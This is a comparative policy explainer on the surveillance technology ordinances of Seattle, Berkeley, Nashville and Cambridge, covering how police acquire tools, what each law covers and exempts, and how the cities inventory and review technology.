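# Surveillance technology ordinances in Seattle, Berkeley, Nashville and Cambridge: scope, process and regulatory power compared

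## What surveillance technology ordinances are and how four cities came to adopt them

A surveillance technology ordinance is a local law that requires city departments, above all the police, to get approval before acquiring or using surveillance technology. Approval usually comes from the elected council, after the department publishes a report on what the technology does and how it might affect residents' privacy and other civil liberties. The council decides whether the city should have the tool at all, and on what terms, whereas a judge issuing a search warrant decides whether officers may search a particular person or place. Seattle and Nashville passed such laws in 2017, and Berkeley and Cambridge, Massachusetts, followed in 2018.

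The technologies at issue include much more than street cameras. A plate reader (also called an ALPR or LPR) is a camera with software that turns images of license plates into searchable records, so police can look up where a car has been or get an alert when it next passes. Facial recognition software can identify a stranger by searching a database for a matching face, or verify someone's identity by checking whether two photographs show the same person. Predictive policing software uses past data, such as crime reports, to forecast where crime will happen or who will be involved. "Automated decision system" is a much broader term for any software that makes a decision, or helps a person make one, by scoring, ranking, matching or predicting. A program that ranks applicants for a city service is an automated decision system even if it uses no data from cameras or sensors, so these systems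 fit awkwardly into laws about surveillance.

### How police acquire technology without a public vote

City councils pass the police budget, but this gives them less control over what the police buy than it seems to. In 2008, Seattle's council barred certain funds from paying for cameras in parks. The police then used other money to put three cameras in Cal Anderson Park without telling the council. In *Surveillance Policy Making by Procurement* (2016), the law professor Catherine Crump uses this case to introduce a larger story about federal grants.

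After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the federal government greatly increased its support for local police. By Crump's tally, the State Homeland Security Program awarded $9.9 billion between fiscal years 2003 and 2014, and the Urban Areas Security Initiative, meant for large cities at high risk of terrorism, awarded another $8.4 billion. The Justice Department's main grant program for local justice agencies added nearly $3.8 billion. The money paid for training, planning and other equipment as well as surveillance technology, and few of the programs recorded how much went to surveillance. The Justice Department did report that in its program's 2012 year, 113 state and local governments used the grants to buy license plate readers and 371 used them to buy video observation equipment. None of the statutes or regulations behind the grants in Crump's case studies required local elected officials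 to take part in the decision.

A council may approve a grant without knowing what the money will buy. Seattle's council authorized its police chief to accept about $3.6 million from the Urban Areas Security Initiative to train first responders. In 2010 the police department spent about $82,500 of it on a small surveillance drone, which the authorization had not mentioned. Councilmembers learned of the drone from the news in 2012, after the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, sued the Federal Aviation Administration for its records of drone flights. "We didn't even know we owned drones," councilmember Nick Licata recalled. Someone then told him that the council had approved the purchase two years before.

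Other routes avoid the budget. Restore the Fourth's *Surveillance Oversight Ordinances*, a guide from a group that campaigns for these laws, lists several: the Defense Department's "1033 Program", which passes on military equipment for the cost of shipping; police foundations, private charities that can buy equipment and lend it to a department; and rich donors who pay directly. Vendors also offer free trials. According to EFF (2025), a department that accepts one skips the formal purchasing process, and by the time the bill arrives, the council is deciding whether to take away something officers already use. A contract may also reach the council on a consent agenda, a list of routine items that members pass in one vote without discussion, or through cooperative purchasing, in which a city buys under a contract that another public body negotiated and holds no bidding of its own.

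These routes also combine. Beryl Lipton of EFF has described how Flock Safety, a large seller of plate readers, helps police departments find federal and state grants and tailor their applications to them. Federal money is still available, and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) has drawn attention to a recent Justice Department grant initiative whose allowable costs are heavily weighted toward surveillance tools.

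Most of this testimony comes from groups that want councils to have more power. Crump chose her three cities (Seattle, Oakland and San Diego) because controversies there had made the facts public, so her cases show how a purchase can escape notice but can't show how often that happens. But a 2014 White House review, prompted by the police response to protests in Ferguson, Missouri, reached a similar conclusion about police equipment in general, finding that local elected officials were "frequently not involved" in decisions about what their police acquired.

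Courts were slow to limit surveillance, and hardly limited much of this technology at all. The Fourth Amendment bars unreasonable searches, but the Supreme Court has long held that people have no reasonable expectation of privacy in what they expose to public view. Rubinstein (2018), in *Privacy Localism*, traced how gradually that rule has shifted. In 1983 the Court held that police needed no warrant to follow a car on public roads with a radio beeper. In 2012 it treated attaching a GPS device to a car and tracking it for 28 days as a search, and in 2018 it protected months of cell phone location records. The 2018 ruling did not extend to conventional security cameras. Rubinstein thought that plate readers and networked cameras, which record everyone who passes instead of following one suspect, would probably stay outside the new rule in ordinary use. Courts also can't act until someone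 discovers the surveillance and brings a case. In the preamble to *Ordinance 124142* (2013), Seattle councilmembers accepted that people generally have no reasonable expectation of privacy in public, but concluded that the city should be judicious anyway.

### The model bill

The best-known answer to the problem is a template from the ACLU. An earlier model ordinance, published by the ACLU of Northern California (2014), included an enforceable use policy and annual reports. In September 2016 the national organization and its partners launched a campaign called Community Control Over Police Surveillance (CCOPS). The partners ranged from the NAACP to the Tenth Amendment Center, which campaigns against federal power. The ACLU's *Community Control Over Police Surveillance Effort Launches with First Wave of Legislation* listed Seattle among a dozen cities where officials were starting work on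 bills, and set out eight principles. The most demanding was that technologies already in use should also need approval.

The ACLU has since revised the template. Under the current version, *An Act To Promote Transparency and Protect Civil Rights and Civil Liberties* (2024), a department needs the council's approval before it seeks money for new surveillance technology, including a grant or a donation. It needs approval again before it acquires or borrows the technology, puts it to a new use, or agrees to share it or its data. The funding rule addresses what happened in Seattle by requiring the council to vote on the drone before anyone applies for the grant.

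The rest of the procedure runs in this order:

- **Disclosure.** The department submits an impact report, which describes the technology, its purpose, its cost, its possible harm to civil rights and the safeguards against that harm. With it comes a use policy: the rules on permitted uses, data retention, sharing and oversight. Both must be on the city's website for at least 21 days before the hearing.
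- **Hearing and vote.** The public testifies and the council votes. It may approve only if the benefits outweigh the costs, the proposal safeguards civil liberties, and the use will not fall disproportionately on any community or group.
- **Annual report.** The department reports how it used the technology, with whom it shared data, what complaints and violations arose and what it all cost. The council then decides whether the technology still meets the test for approval. If it does not, the council must end the use or change the policy.
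- **Enforcement.** Any person may sue over a violation, and the city pays the legal fees of a plaintiff who wins. A knowing violation is a misdemeanor, with a fine of up to $2,500. The city must delete data that it collected in breach of the law and may not use it as evidence against a member of the public.

Departments have 120 days to start the approval process for technology they already use. If the council has not approved the use within 180 days of receiving the documents, the department must stop using the technology until the council approves it.

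The template is not binding, and its 2024 text was written after all four ordinances. Cities have adopted some parts more often than others. According to the defense lawyers' association NACDL, almost all such laws require a vote by an elected body, and most require an impact report and use policies. Many require annual reports, and several include some enforcement mechanism.

Adoption of CCOPS laws has slowed considerably, by the ACLU's counts. The ACLU had counted 12 jurisdictions with such laws when Cambridge acted in December 2018, and its senior policy counsel, Chad Marlow, hailed Dayton and Detroit as the 20th and 21st in 2021. The ACLU of Georgia's *Protect our Privacy*, last updated on December 3, 2026, counts 26 jurisdictions with nearly 18 million people.

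The number depends on which laws are counted, and 26 is best read as the ACLU's count of the laws it recognizes as CCOPS ordinances. *New CCOPS on the Beat*, by S.T.O.P., a New York group that opposes mass surveillance, found 15 CCOPS ordinances in February 2020, but at least 25 localities with some limit on police surveillance or oversight of it by January 2021. Restore the Fourth's list includes New York City's law even though the council there cannot refuse the police a technology. Several cities have also legislated in 2026. Austin's council voted 10–0 in April for rules on how departments acquire and use surveillance technology, according to the local tracker Y'ALL, City Hall (2026). Atlanta's council passed an ordinance on December 7 (Toone, 2026, *Atlanta City Council passes surveillance oversight ordinance*). Shortly before the vote, the ACLU of Georgia had objected that the bill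 required council approval only for technologies in its highest risk tier.

### How the four laws came about

Seattle passed two surveillance laws. Drones and a wireless "mesh" network prompted the first. The police had used a homeland security grant to set up the network, which had dozens of cameras and 158 access points, and privacy groups feared it could track people's phones. The mayor grounded the drones, the police switched the network off, and the city spent $150,000 in 2018 to take it down, according to Madison Park Times' *Seattle Council updating legislation regulating surveillance technology*. In March 2013 the council voted 9–0 to require its own approval before any department acquired surveillance equipment. Rubinstein calls this the first ordinance of its kind in the country.

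Seattle's 2013 ordinance covered only equipment and carried no penalties. In 2016 a newspaper revealed that the police had bought Geofeedia, a tool for tracking social media posts, without going to the council. A police spokesperson conceded that the purchase should have gone through the ordinance, but sources inside the department told a television station that the law applied to hardware and not to software. Rubinstein thought it quite possible that the police had never sought approval under the law. The council repealed it and based its replacement on a draft by the ACLU of Washington, which a working group of city officials, police and advocates revised over several months. In the preamble to *Ordinance 125376* (2017), the Seattle City Council gave as its reason that a law limited to equipment was inadequate, as public concern over Geofeedia and a second social media tool, Babel Street,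 had shown. The mayor signed the new ordinance on August 2, 2017.

Restore the Fourth, which tracks laws that grew out of the campaign, describes Nashville's as an independent creation. Councilmember Dave Rosenberg wrote it because he was worried about license plate readers. Police in Belle Meade, a small separate city inside the county, had put one up beside a main road to log every passing car. Rosenberg told WPLN, Nashville's public radio station, that he did not want a place where "every road is lined with cameras", and that if other equipment were added, the authorities would soon be able to map people's movements across the city. The council restricted plate readers and required departments to go through council review before installing new kinds of surveillance technology or greatly expanding existing ones. Belle Meade kept its camera and was preparing to buy as many as 19 more. The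 council's attorney thought the law did not apply to a satellite city's police work.

In Berkeley, organized privacy advocates concerned about immigration enforcement pushed for the ordinance. The ACLU says its campaign became more urgent after Donald Trump's election in November 2016, because councils could use these laws to stop the secret sharing of data with federal immigration authorities. Brian Hofer of Oakland Privacy made the same case when Berkeley's council voted unanimously for its ordinance in March 2018. He pointed to two other California cities, Alameda and Culver City, which had learned only through public debate that immigration officers might get their plate reader data. Berkeley's council had received 193 letters and emails on the bill. Berkeley was the first city in California to pass such a law, according to East Bay Express' *Berkeley Council Approves Surveillance Technology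 Oversight Ordinance*.

Cambridge took longer to adopt its ordinance, apparently with less conflict. The ACLU of Massachusetts spent two years working on the text with the city manager's office, the city's lawyers and the police commissioner, Branville Bard, who praised the result when the council passed it in December 2018. The law may have had an effect even before it passed, since Restore the Fourth reports, citing documents, that the prospect of an ordinance prevented a partnership between the Cambridge police and Ring, Amazon's doorbell-camera company.

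### Who runs each city

Seattle and Nashville each have an elected mayor who runs the city departments and a separately elected council that serves as the legislature. Nashville's government also covers the surrounding Davidson County. Seattle's mayor appoints the police chief and can dismiss the chief at will. Requests to acquire surveillance technology in Seattle come from the executive branch, and the council votes on them. Because the council approves requests by ordinance, the bill then goes to the mayor for signature.

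In Berkeley and Cambridge, the council hires a city manager, who runs the departments, including the police, and submits requests for approval to the council. Each city's mayor sits on the council and has no veto. Voters elect the mayor directly in Berkeley, while Cambridge's councillors choose one of themselves. Because the official who proposes a technology works for the council that decides whether to approve it, a refusal should be easier to enforce, though the council also depends on the manager's staff for most of what it knows about the technology.

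An elected mayor can resist the council more strongly. According to EFF, Denver Mayor Mike Johnston extended the city's contract with Flock Safety in 2025 after the council had unanimously rejected it.

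## Deciding which technologies and which agencies the law covers

Before a council votes on a product under its surveillance ordinance, someone has to conclude that the product is surveillance technology and that the ordinance binds the agency buying it. In 2016, people inside Seattle's police department could argue that the city's law did not cover Geofeedia because the law was about equipment and Geofeedia was software.

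Seattle currently defines surveillance technology by its purpose, while Nashville defines it by its capabilities. Berkeley considers both purpose and actual use. Cambridge started from the same template as Nashville and probably kept the template's approach.

### The four definitions

Seattle City Council's *CB 118930* (2017), the bill that became the city's ordinance, defines surveillance technology as any electronic device, software program or hosted software "designed or primarily intended to be used for the purpose of surveillance". Hosted software runs on the vendor's computers, and the city subscribes to it. Under the bill, surveillance means watching or analyzing what "identifiable individuals" do or where they go, if this is reasonably likely to raise concerns about civil liberties, free speech or association, racial equity or social justice. People can reasonably disagree about what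 raises such concerns, so city officials make a written determination for each product they review, and the council can overrule it. The ordinance removes one doubt about plate readers by counting a person as identifiable if license plate data, combined with any other record, would reveal who they are.

Seattle's 2013 law covered equipment "capable of capturing or recording data" about people's activities, even if it did so inadvertently. In 2017 the council added software, but it also changed the test from a technology's capability to its purpose.

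Berkeley's test leaves less to judgment because nobody has to decide whether a device's data collection is troubling. The city's municipal code covers an electronic device or similar tool "used, designed, or primarily intended to collect" audio, visual, location, biometric or similar information that is "specifically associated with, or capable of being associated with, any individual or group". The word "used" also makes the definition wider than Seattle's, because it brings in products designed for something else. If a city employee films a crowd with a drone meant for roof inspections, the drone meets the Berkeley definition.

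Nashville's definition covers any "electronic surveillance device, hardware, or software" if it is "capable of" gathering, storing, analyzing, monitoring or sharing information that someone could tie to a specific individual or group. It also covers any system or vehicle that carries such a device. The wording closely follows the ACLU of Massachusetts' *Sample Ordinance* (2017). One weakness is that Nashville's law does not define "surveillance". If that word modifies "hardware" and "software" as well as "device", a product must be a surveillance product before its capabilities matter.

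The city's archive page for the bill, Nashville Metro Council's *Ordinance No. BL2017-646* (2017), prints Rosenberg's original followed by two amendments. The second amendment replaced everything after the enacting clause with a complete new text. The council last amended the bill on May 16, 2017, and passed it on third reading on June 6, and the mayor signed it the next day. A week later, Tenth Amendment Center (2017) reproduced the new law's list of examples, which matches the second amendment and differs from the original, so the second amendment is the version that became law.

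Cambridge's law is Chapter 2.128 of its municipal code. City of Cambridge's *Surveillance Use Policy* (2019) places the definition of surveillance technology at section 2.128.020(G). City of Cambridge's *Surveillance Technology Ordinance* (2018) is an earlier draft, dated April 13, 2018, with different section numbers. According to Crockford's *Cambridge City Council passes surveillance oversight ordinance in unanimous vote* (2018), the council adopted a November 2018 version with a few last changes. The definitions changed between the April draft and the enacted law, which added a separate definition of "Identifiable Individual".

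The draft used the ACLU's capability wording, and the city's later documents suggest that the enacted law stayed close to it. The 2019 policy lists the purposes for which departments other than the police may use surveillance technology, including financial transactions, operating city vehicles, communicating with residents and asking them for feedback. Few people would call these surveillance, so the list makes most sense if the definition depends on what a tool can record. The Tenth Amendment Center quotes a council resolution that describes the chapter as covering biometric technology and "facial recognition software and databases", which is close to an entry in the draft's list of examples.

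### What purpose tests and capability tests catch

Suppose a city wants to put cameras on lampposts to count pedestrians. Seattle's definition of surveillance technology probably excludes them because their purpose is to count people, not to watch identifiable individuals. The department would then not have to write an impact report, which seems proportionate if the cameras do nothing else. But the cameras might also record faces well enough for a detective to use, and that capability counts for little under a purpose test. The test also relies on what the department and the vendor say a product is for, and both may prefer to avoid a public hearing.

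Seattle's ordinance partly makes up for this by applying a capability test after approval. It defines "surveillance capability" as the ability to collect data that someone could use to surveil, even if the city blurs or anonymizes the data. A material change in an approved technology's surveillance capabilities requires an updated impact report. The pedestrian counter never went to the council, so it has no report to update. The council could still designate it as surveillance technology at any time, but only if a member noticed that its capabilities had changed.

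Whether Berkeley's law covered the counter would depend on the images. The counter would fall outside the law if they were too coarse to associate with anyone. If an officer could pick out a suspect in the footage and began using it for that, the law would cover the same hardware because of the word "used".

A capability test covers the cameras from the start because they can record people. It also covers many things nobody is worried about, such as desktop computers and phones, because they can store, analyze and share information about individuals. A city that uses a capability test therefore needs exemptions to make the law workable, and each exemption is a possible loophole.

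Nashville's law exempts technology that collects data in anonymized form or immediately deletes any data that is not anonymized. This exemption fits the pedestrian counter almost exactly. A camera that counted heads and discarded each image at once would need no vote. The ordinance does not define "anonymized" or make anyone responsible for checking that data is deleted. A change to a software setting could make the camera start saving images, with no purchase or installation to alert the council.

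### What a list of examples adds

Naming a technology in the law makes clear that it is covered. Berkeley's code names nine kinds, including plate readers, body-worn cameras, gunshot detectors and cell site simulators, which imitate a phone tower so that nearby phones connect to them. Nashville's law names 14. Both lists are open-ended, so a technology missing from them can still meet the general definition. Seattle has no list and relies on its written determinations to establish which technologies are covered.

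Removing a technology from a list of examples can also weaken the case that the law covers it. Rosenberg's original bill listed 17 examples. The enacted text dropped electronic toll readers, gunshot detection, and software that integrates or analyzes data from surveillance technology, an entry that had included predictive policing software. The general definition may still cover them, but a city lawyer could cite the deletions as evidence that the council meant to exclude them.

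The deletion of integrating software may have mattered when Nashville's police began using Fusus, which combines public and private camera feeds on one live map. The police signed a contract for it in 2022 without going to the council, and the mayor learned of it only in January 2024. In Nashville Scene's *How Much Surveillance Power Will Nashville Give Its Police?*, deputy chief Greg Blair recalled that six or seven city attorneys had discussed the ordinance and its definitions and "couldn't agree". The attorneys told the police to turn off the camera feeds.

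As worded, the general definition covers Fusus, software that can monitor and share video of people. WPLN's *Nashville enacts guardrails for future police surveillance technology contracts* reports that officials eventually realized the system needed the council's approval. By then the police had used it for more than a year, so during that time the unclear definition had much the same effect as an exemption.

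### Devices the laws exempt

The cities differ most on body-worn cameras. Seattle counts them, along with cameras in or on police vehicles, as surveillance technology but exempts both from all of the ordinance's requirements. Berkeley names body-worn cameras as a covered technology. Nashville exempts manually operated handheld cameras only if they are "non-wearable", so the exemption doesn't cover an officer's body camera.

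Seattle's exemption for vehicle cameras is awkward because plate readers are often mounted on patrol cars. Cambridge's April draft used the same wording, and the ACLU warned in Privacy SOS's *Cambridge surveillance oversight ordinance draft* that this wording could be interpreted as exempting plate readers. Cambridge has not interpreted its final law that way. The sample entry in its 2019 policy's annual report form describes plate readers on "police and traffic enforcement vehicles".

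Security cameras on public buildings are less contentious, but the exact wording decides how far the exemption spreads into the street:

- Seattle exempts cameras on city property "solely for security purposes", and cameras that solely protect infrastructure such as reservoirs.
- Nashville exempts technology installed to secure a building or facility against unlawful entry or unauthorized access.
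- Berkeley exempts "stationary security cameras affixed to City property or facilities".

Berkeley's version of the exemption omits "solely", and a lamppost may be city property, so a police department could try to use the exemption for a whole network of street cameras. A good argument against that reading is that Berkeley's exemptions lapse when a device includes a covered technology, and the code lists video cameras that can transmit remotely as covered. Taken to its limit, though, that argument would cancel the exemption for nearly every modern security camera. The city has avoided the problem by submitting street cameras for approval. Its *Surveillance Technology Ordinance Submission for External Fixed Surveillance Cameras* (2025) asked the council to accept a report on Flock Safety video cameras.

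Seattle's and Cambridge's ordinances also cover police cameras in public places. The Cambridge Police Department's policy on its camera system requires compliance with the surveillance ordinance. In September 2025, Seattle's council voted 7–2 to allow cameras in three more areas and to let police watch the transportation department's traffic cameras (Seattle City Council, *Council approves pair of public safety technology bills*, 2025). Seattle's 2013 law exempted cameras meant to record "traffic patterns and/or traffic violations." The 2017 law exempts only those that solely record violations, as state law authorizes, so cameras that monitor traffic flow are no longer automatically exempt.

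Seattle's ordinance also excludes information that people gave knowingly and voluntarily, or had a "clear and conspicuous opportunity" to withhold. Its example is personal information that someone submits to receive a city service. The ordinance leaves open whether a person who walks past a camera with a warning sign has had a chance to opt out. Neither Berkeley nor Nashville has a consent exemption.

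The remaining exemptions mostly keep ordinary equipment out of the process. Berkeley and Nashville exempt office hardware, radios and binoculars that cannot record. Berkeley also exempts medical equipment, the city's own cybersecurity systems, and unmodified phones that staff use for city business. Seattle exempts technology that monitors only city employees in their work.

### Five technologies under the four laws

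The table below does not account for the exceptions for emergencies and criminal investigations. In the Cambridge column, "probably" marks an answer based on the April 2018 draft, which the council revised before passing it.

| Technology | Seattle (Chapter 14.18) | Berkeley (Chapter 2.99) | Nashville (section 13.08.080) | Cambridge (Chapter 2.128) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed plate reader | Covered: plate data can make a person identifiable (14.18.010). Exempt if it solely records traffic violations (14.18.030.B.3) | Covered: on the list (2.99.020(1)) | Covered: on the list (A(2)(a)(ii)), with separate rules in G | Covered: the city's annual report form uses plate readers as its example (definition at 2.128.020(G)) |
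| Body-worn camera | Exempt (14.18.030.B.1) | Covered: on the list (2.99.020(1)) | Covered as video recording technology (A(2)(a)(vii)) | Probably covered: on the draft's list |
| City hall entrance camera | Exempt if solely for security (14.18.030.B.4) | Exempt if it includes no other covered technology (2.99.020(1)(i)) | Exempt (F) | Probably exempt: the draft exempted security cameras on city property |
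| Gunshot detector | Open: depends on whether its purpose is to observe identifiable people (14.18.010) | Covered: on the list (2.99.020(1)) | Open: may meet the general definition (A(2)), but the council took it off the list | Probably covered: on the draft's list |
| Police drone with a camera | Covered if designed or primarily intended for watching people (14.18.010) | Covered if used to collect images of people (2.99.020(1)) | Covered as a vehicle carrying a surveillance device (A(2)) | Covered: the ACLU of Massachusetts named drones when the law passed |

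The hardest case is the gunshot detector, a network of microphones that detects gunfire and estimates where a shot came from. A vendor can fairly describe its purpose as locating a noise, but it may also observe identifiable people, depending on how much speech the microphones pick up and who can listen to the recordings. Berkeley avoids this question by naming gunshot detectors in its ordinance.

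The evidence that Cambridge's law covers drones comes from ACLU of Massachusetts' *Cambridge passes law requiring community control*, which gives them as an example of what police can no longer acquire without public engagement. Neither Berkeley's list nor Nashville's names drones, so whether those laws cover them depends on the general definitions.

In Nashville, covered technology does not always need a council vote. A department may install more unmanned devices of a type it already uses, as long as the number grows by no more than 50 percent since the ordinance took effect or since the council's last approval. A department with 100 street cameras could add 50. A separate clause requires approval for "acquiring new surveillance technology". The allowance has an effect only if "new" means a new type of technology, but the ordinance does not define the word.

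### How Nashville's later amendments changed its law

The 2017 law did more than require approval for license plate readers. It banned the operation of any reader installed on a public right of way, except for vehicle emissions testing. The archived text runs together two definitions of "license plate scanner" without showing which one the council struck out, but a fixed police reader meets both.

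The council replaced that ban on February 1, 2022, by 22 votes to 14, according to The Vanderbilt Hustler. The new subsection G let departments use plate readers for listed purposes, such as investigating violent crime, finding stolen vehicles and detecting parking offenses, after a six-month pilot and a further council vote. It did not change the general definition of surveillance technology or the list of exempt agencies. Bob Mendes, a councilmember critical of the bill, annotated it two days before the vote in *Ordinance No. BL2021-961* (Mendes, 2022). He complained that it was hard to work out which city staff the bill bound. Some clauses applied to any department with a plate reader, and others appeared to apply only to the police.

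Further amendments mostly concerned how the city could use the readers. One, which passed 32–1, was meant to stop police from doing more for immigration enforcement than state and federal law require, according to WPLN's *Metro Council finds workaround*. In August 2022, a bill to ban using the readers to enforce abortion laws passed the second of its three votes, according to The Star News Network's *Metro Council Poised to Approve Measure Banning LPR Use* (2022). The Pamphleteer's *BL2023-71* (2023) describes a third change, to the rules for placing and removing readers and for the signs beside them.

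In March 2025, the council voted 28–7 for rules on a "community safety camera network" (The Pamphleteer, *BL2025-690*, 2025). According to WPLN, the term covers cameras installed by the police and private cameras whose owners have opted in to a network that police can access. The city's lawyers had disagreed about this kind of system. EFF objected before the vote that such rules would give too little protection and that the city should not buy a system like Fusus at all.

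### Which agencies the laws bind

Seattle's ordinance applies to city departments but exempts the Municipal Court and the Public Library. Berkeley's code requires the city manager to seek approval, and its definitions and approval rules name no exempt agency. Cambridge's use policy applies to every department that has or may acquire surveillance technology, according to the City of Cambridge's *City Manager Submits Surveillance Technology Documents to City Council and the Public* (2019).

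Nashville's exemptions leave the largest gap. The law does not apply to the city's electric service, its airport authority, its transit authority or the Metropolitan Development and Housing Agency. As a result, cameras that the council never had to consider may record passengers and public housing tenants.

The housing agency's exemption doesn't extend to other agencies working on its property. Nashville's police spent several years considering ShotSpotter, a gunshot detection system, for areas that included the housing agency's properties, and kept it in their budget requests from 2021 on. If gunshot detectors count as surveillance technology, the police would have needed approval to buy them. The housing agency could have bought the same sensors for the same buildings without a vote. Blair told the Nashville Scene in 2024 that the police were no longer pursuing the system.

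A department cannot avoid the law by having a contractor do the work. Seattle's ordinance treats a department as acquiring surveillance technology if the department directs an outside body to acquire or operate it. Nashville's applies to anyone acting on the city government's behalf. But neither law stops a shop owner from putting up a camera, or a separate city such as Belle Meade from running its own license plate reader.

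Private cameras matter more when police can easily find or watch them. Nashville's police had more than 1,100 home and business cameras registered in Fusus in February 2024. In a later dispute over downtown cameras, the city's Community Review Board warned that buying them through a private agency raised questions about who would control the data, how long it would be kept and who could share it. The council rejected the cameras, according to NewsChannel 5's *Metro Council rejects downtown surveillance cameras in split vote*.

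## Listing what the city already has and sorting new purchases

When a surveillance ordinance takes effect, the police already have cameras, plate readers and software that the council never reviewed. Departments also keep buying technology, most of which has nothing to do with surveillance. Before its council can vote on anything, a city therefore has to find the technology it already uses and bring it under the law, and decide whether the law applies to each new purchase.

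### Technology already in use

Seattle required each department to list the surveillance technology it was using or state that it had none. The chief technology officer, who runs the city's information technology department, had 90 days to combine these responses into a master list and propose an order of review. The text that the Seattle City Council passed in 2017 let departments keep using everything on the list while the reviews were pending, but they had to send the council at least one request for approval a month, starting by the end of March 2018.

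Seattle filed its list on November 30, 2017, the last day allowed. City of Seattle's *Master List of Surveillance Technologies* (2017) has 28 entries: 19 for the police and three each for the fire department, the transportation department and City Light, the city's electric utility. Every other department covered by the law reported none. To compile the list, the mayor's office emailed all city staff, and privacy officials then met with each department to go through a checklist. The city described the result as the departments' "best effort" and promised to add any technologies it found later.

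The officials sometimes listed more than the ordinance required. Plate readers mounted on police and parking enforcement vehicles are at the top of the police list, although the ordinance exempts cameras in or on police vehicles. City Light listed the binoculars and spotting scope that its investigators use to read distant meters, although the definition covers only electronic devices and software. The police list includes helicopters and drones that belong to the county sheriff or the state patrol, because Seattle officers sometimes ask for their help. There are more tools than entries, since a single entry for undercover work covers hidden microphones, hidden cameras and tracking devices.

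Seattle then fell far behind. Even if the rule required one request a month for the whole city, rather than one per department, the council should have had 22 by the end of 2019. According to *Annual Surveillance Usage Review for 2019* (Judge and Jones, 2020), the city's privacy office had completed 12 impact reports by then for the council to consider in 2020. The council had approved two technologies, the transportation department's traffic cameras and plate readers, both in September 2019. A year later, it had still not approved any police technology. It did not approve the police's tracking devices, which were on the 2017 list, until March 2023.

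Much of the delay came from the work each item required. Government Technology's *Seattle Inches Forward on Surveillance Tech Oversight*, a 2019 Seattle Times article, put the time for one impact report at six to seven months. The finished reports on the two transportation technologies were 150 pages each, and councilmembers postponed their vote partly because the reports were so dense. A 2018 amendment had also added a review by an outside working group.

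The delay had little effect on the departments because Seattle's ordinance lacks the model bill's 180-day cutoff, so the police could keep using their tools for years while the reports were pending. Arguably, a department that misses the monthly schedule loses its permission, because the ordinance makes that permission conditional on following the procedure. But someone would have had to pursue that argument, and an order to switch off the 911 recording system, which was on the list, was never likely.

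By mid-2019 the list had grown to 29 technologies. The September 2025 list has 14, of which 13 belong to the police. An entry can disappear because a department stopped using the tool, but also because the chief technology officer corrected the list or the council declared that the item is not surveillance technology. The drop alone therefore doesn't show that Seattle has given up half of its surveillance technology.

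Berkeley Municipal Code's *Compliance for Existing Surveillance Technology* (2018) required the city manager to submit an acquisition report and a proposed use policy for every existing technology at the council's first meeting in November 2018. This single deadline fell less than eight months after the council voted for the ordinance, which was little more time than Seattle needed for one report. The section contains no penalty for lateness and no fallback date, and it is unclear whether the manager met the deadline for every technology.

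Cambridge gave itself a year to report on the surveillance technologies it already used, and it met the deadline. Crockford explained when the law passed that city agencies had to submit all their existing technologies to the council for approval, together with impact assessments. The first annual report, covering everything in use, was due on December 10, 2019. The City of Cambridge posted it on November 27, along with its impact reports and general use policy, for a council meeting on December 9. The City of Cambridge's next *Annual Surveillance Reports* (2020) came out on February 28, two days before the due date. It covers technologies including an emergency data system at the city's emergency communications department and a database for tracking trespassers.

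Cambridge in effect repeats its inventory every year, because departments must list every surveillance technology they used in the past year. A tool that someone forgot in 2019 can still be added in any later report. Seattle's master list started from a single date, September 1, 2017, and correcting an omission depends on someone noticing it.

Nashville's ordinance appears to require no inventory. The council never had to review the cameras and software that departments already owned in 2017, and this also weakens the 50 percent limit on adding devices without a vote. To check that limit, a councilmember needs to know how many devices a department had at the start, and the department may be the only source for that number.

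### How Seattle decides whether the law applies to a purchase

Of the four cities, Seattle has the most formal procedure for new technology, and it publishes the results. Seattle Information Technology's *2026 Second Quarter Surveillance Technology Determination Report* (2026) explains that city employees must submit a "Privacy and Surveillance Assessment" before their department may acquire any technology that is not already standard in the city. The privacy office sets aside requests that don't belong in the process, such as duplicates and consultants' contracts, and reviews the rest.

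The first question on the reviewer's form is whether surveillance is the technology's "primary purpose". This is slightly narrower than the ordinance's own test, "designed or primarily intended". If a department buys a product designed for surveillance but plans to use it for something else, a reviewer could answer "no" even though the product meets the legal definition.

Nine exclusions follow. Eight match exemptions in the ordinance, such as those for body-worn cameras and for information that people provide voluntarily. The ninth, for "technologies used for everyday office use", does not appear in the ordinance the council passed in 2017. It sensibly keeps word processors out of the process, but its limits depend on what officials count as office use. In 2026 the privacy office cited it, along with two other exclusions, for a replacement camera in a police evidence room.

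The form ends with four inclusion criteria:

- The technology affects disadvantaged groups disproportionately.
- Outside bodies are highly likely to receive identifiable information and use it for purposes other than serving the city.
- The technology collects personally identifiable data, even if the city later obscures it or removes the names.
- The technology raises reasonable concerns about civil liberties, free speech or association, racial equity or social justice.

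The ordinance requires officials to consider the first two of these subjects when deciding whether something is surveillance technology. But if the reviewer answers "no" to the opening question, the review can end before reaching them. Seattle Information Technology's *2025 Third Quarter Surveillance Technology Determination Report* (2025) includes the form for Promise Pay, which lets utility customers with overdue bills set up payment plans. The reviewer decided it did not meet the definition and marked every inclusion criterion "N/A", including the one about disadvantaged groups. The decision was probably right, since a payment tool doesn't watch anyone. But people who are behind on their water bills may well be poorer than average, and the form doesn't show that anyone considered them.

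The privacy office puts each decision in writing. If it finds that a product is not surveillance technology, the department may rely on that finding and buy the product. If the product is surveillance technology, the department must write a new impact report and get the council's approval, unless an exemption applies or a report the council has already approved covers the product.

Within 30 days of the end of each quarter, the chief technology officer must send the council a list of everything the office reviewed, with reasons. Copies go to the city auditor, the inspector general who oversees the police, and the leaders of the outside working group. The list also goes on the city's website, which the 2017 text did not require.

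The council can overrule any of these decisions at any time, whether or not the technology was classed as surveillance. It can also ask for a report without disputing the label. In 2017 city officials concluded that Mark43, the police department's new records system, was not surveillance technology, but the council had ordered an impact report on it, and the police agreed to write one and consult the public.

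Cambridge has a simpler procedure. Under the city's 2019 use policy, departments use a form to tell the city solicitor about technology that "may be" surveillance technology, including what data it collects and who receives it. The policy does not require the city to publish these forms or a list of the solicitor's answers, so a resident would find it harder to learn what the city had decided to leave out. In Nashville, the question of Fusus went to the city's attorneys.

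### What the filter did in the second quarter of 2026

Between April and June 2026, Seattle's privacy office received 105 requests, of which 104 were applicable. It found that 14 of the 104 involved surveillance technology. The document lists only 13 of these together. The fourteenth, the fire department's drones, appears separately because it was the only technology that needed a new impact report.

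The only surveillance technology in the third quarter of 2025 was Verkada Guest, a system for checking in visitors at police headquarters. The office exempted it because visitors enter their own details.

| Outcome | July–September 2025 | April–June 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Applicable reviews | 67 | 104 |
| Not surveillance technology | 66 | 90 |
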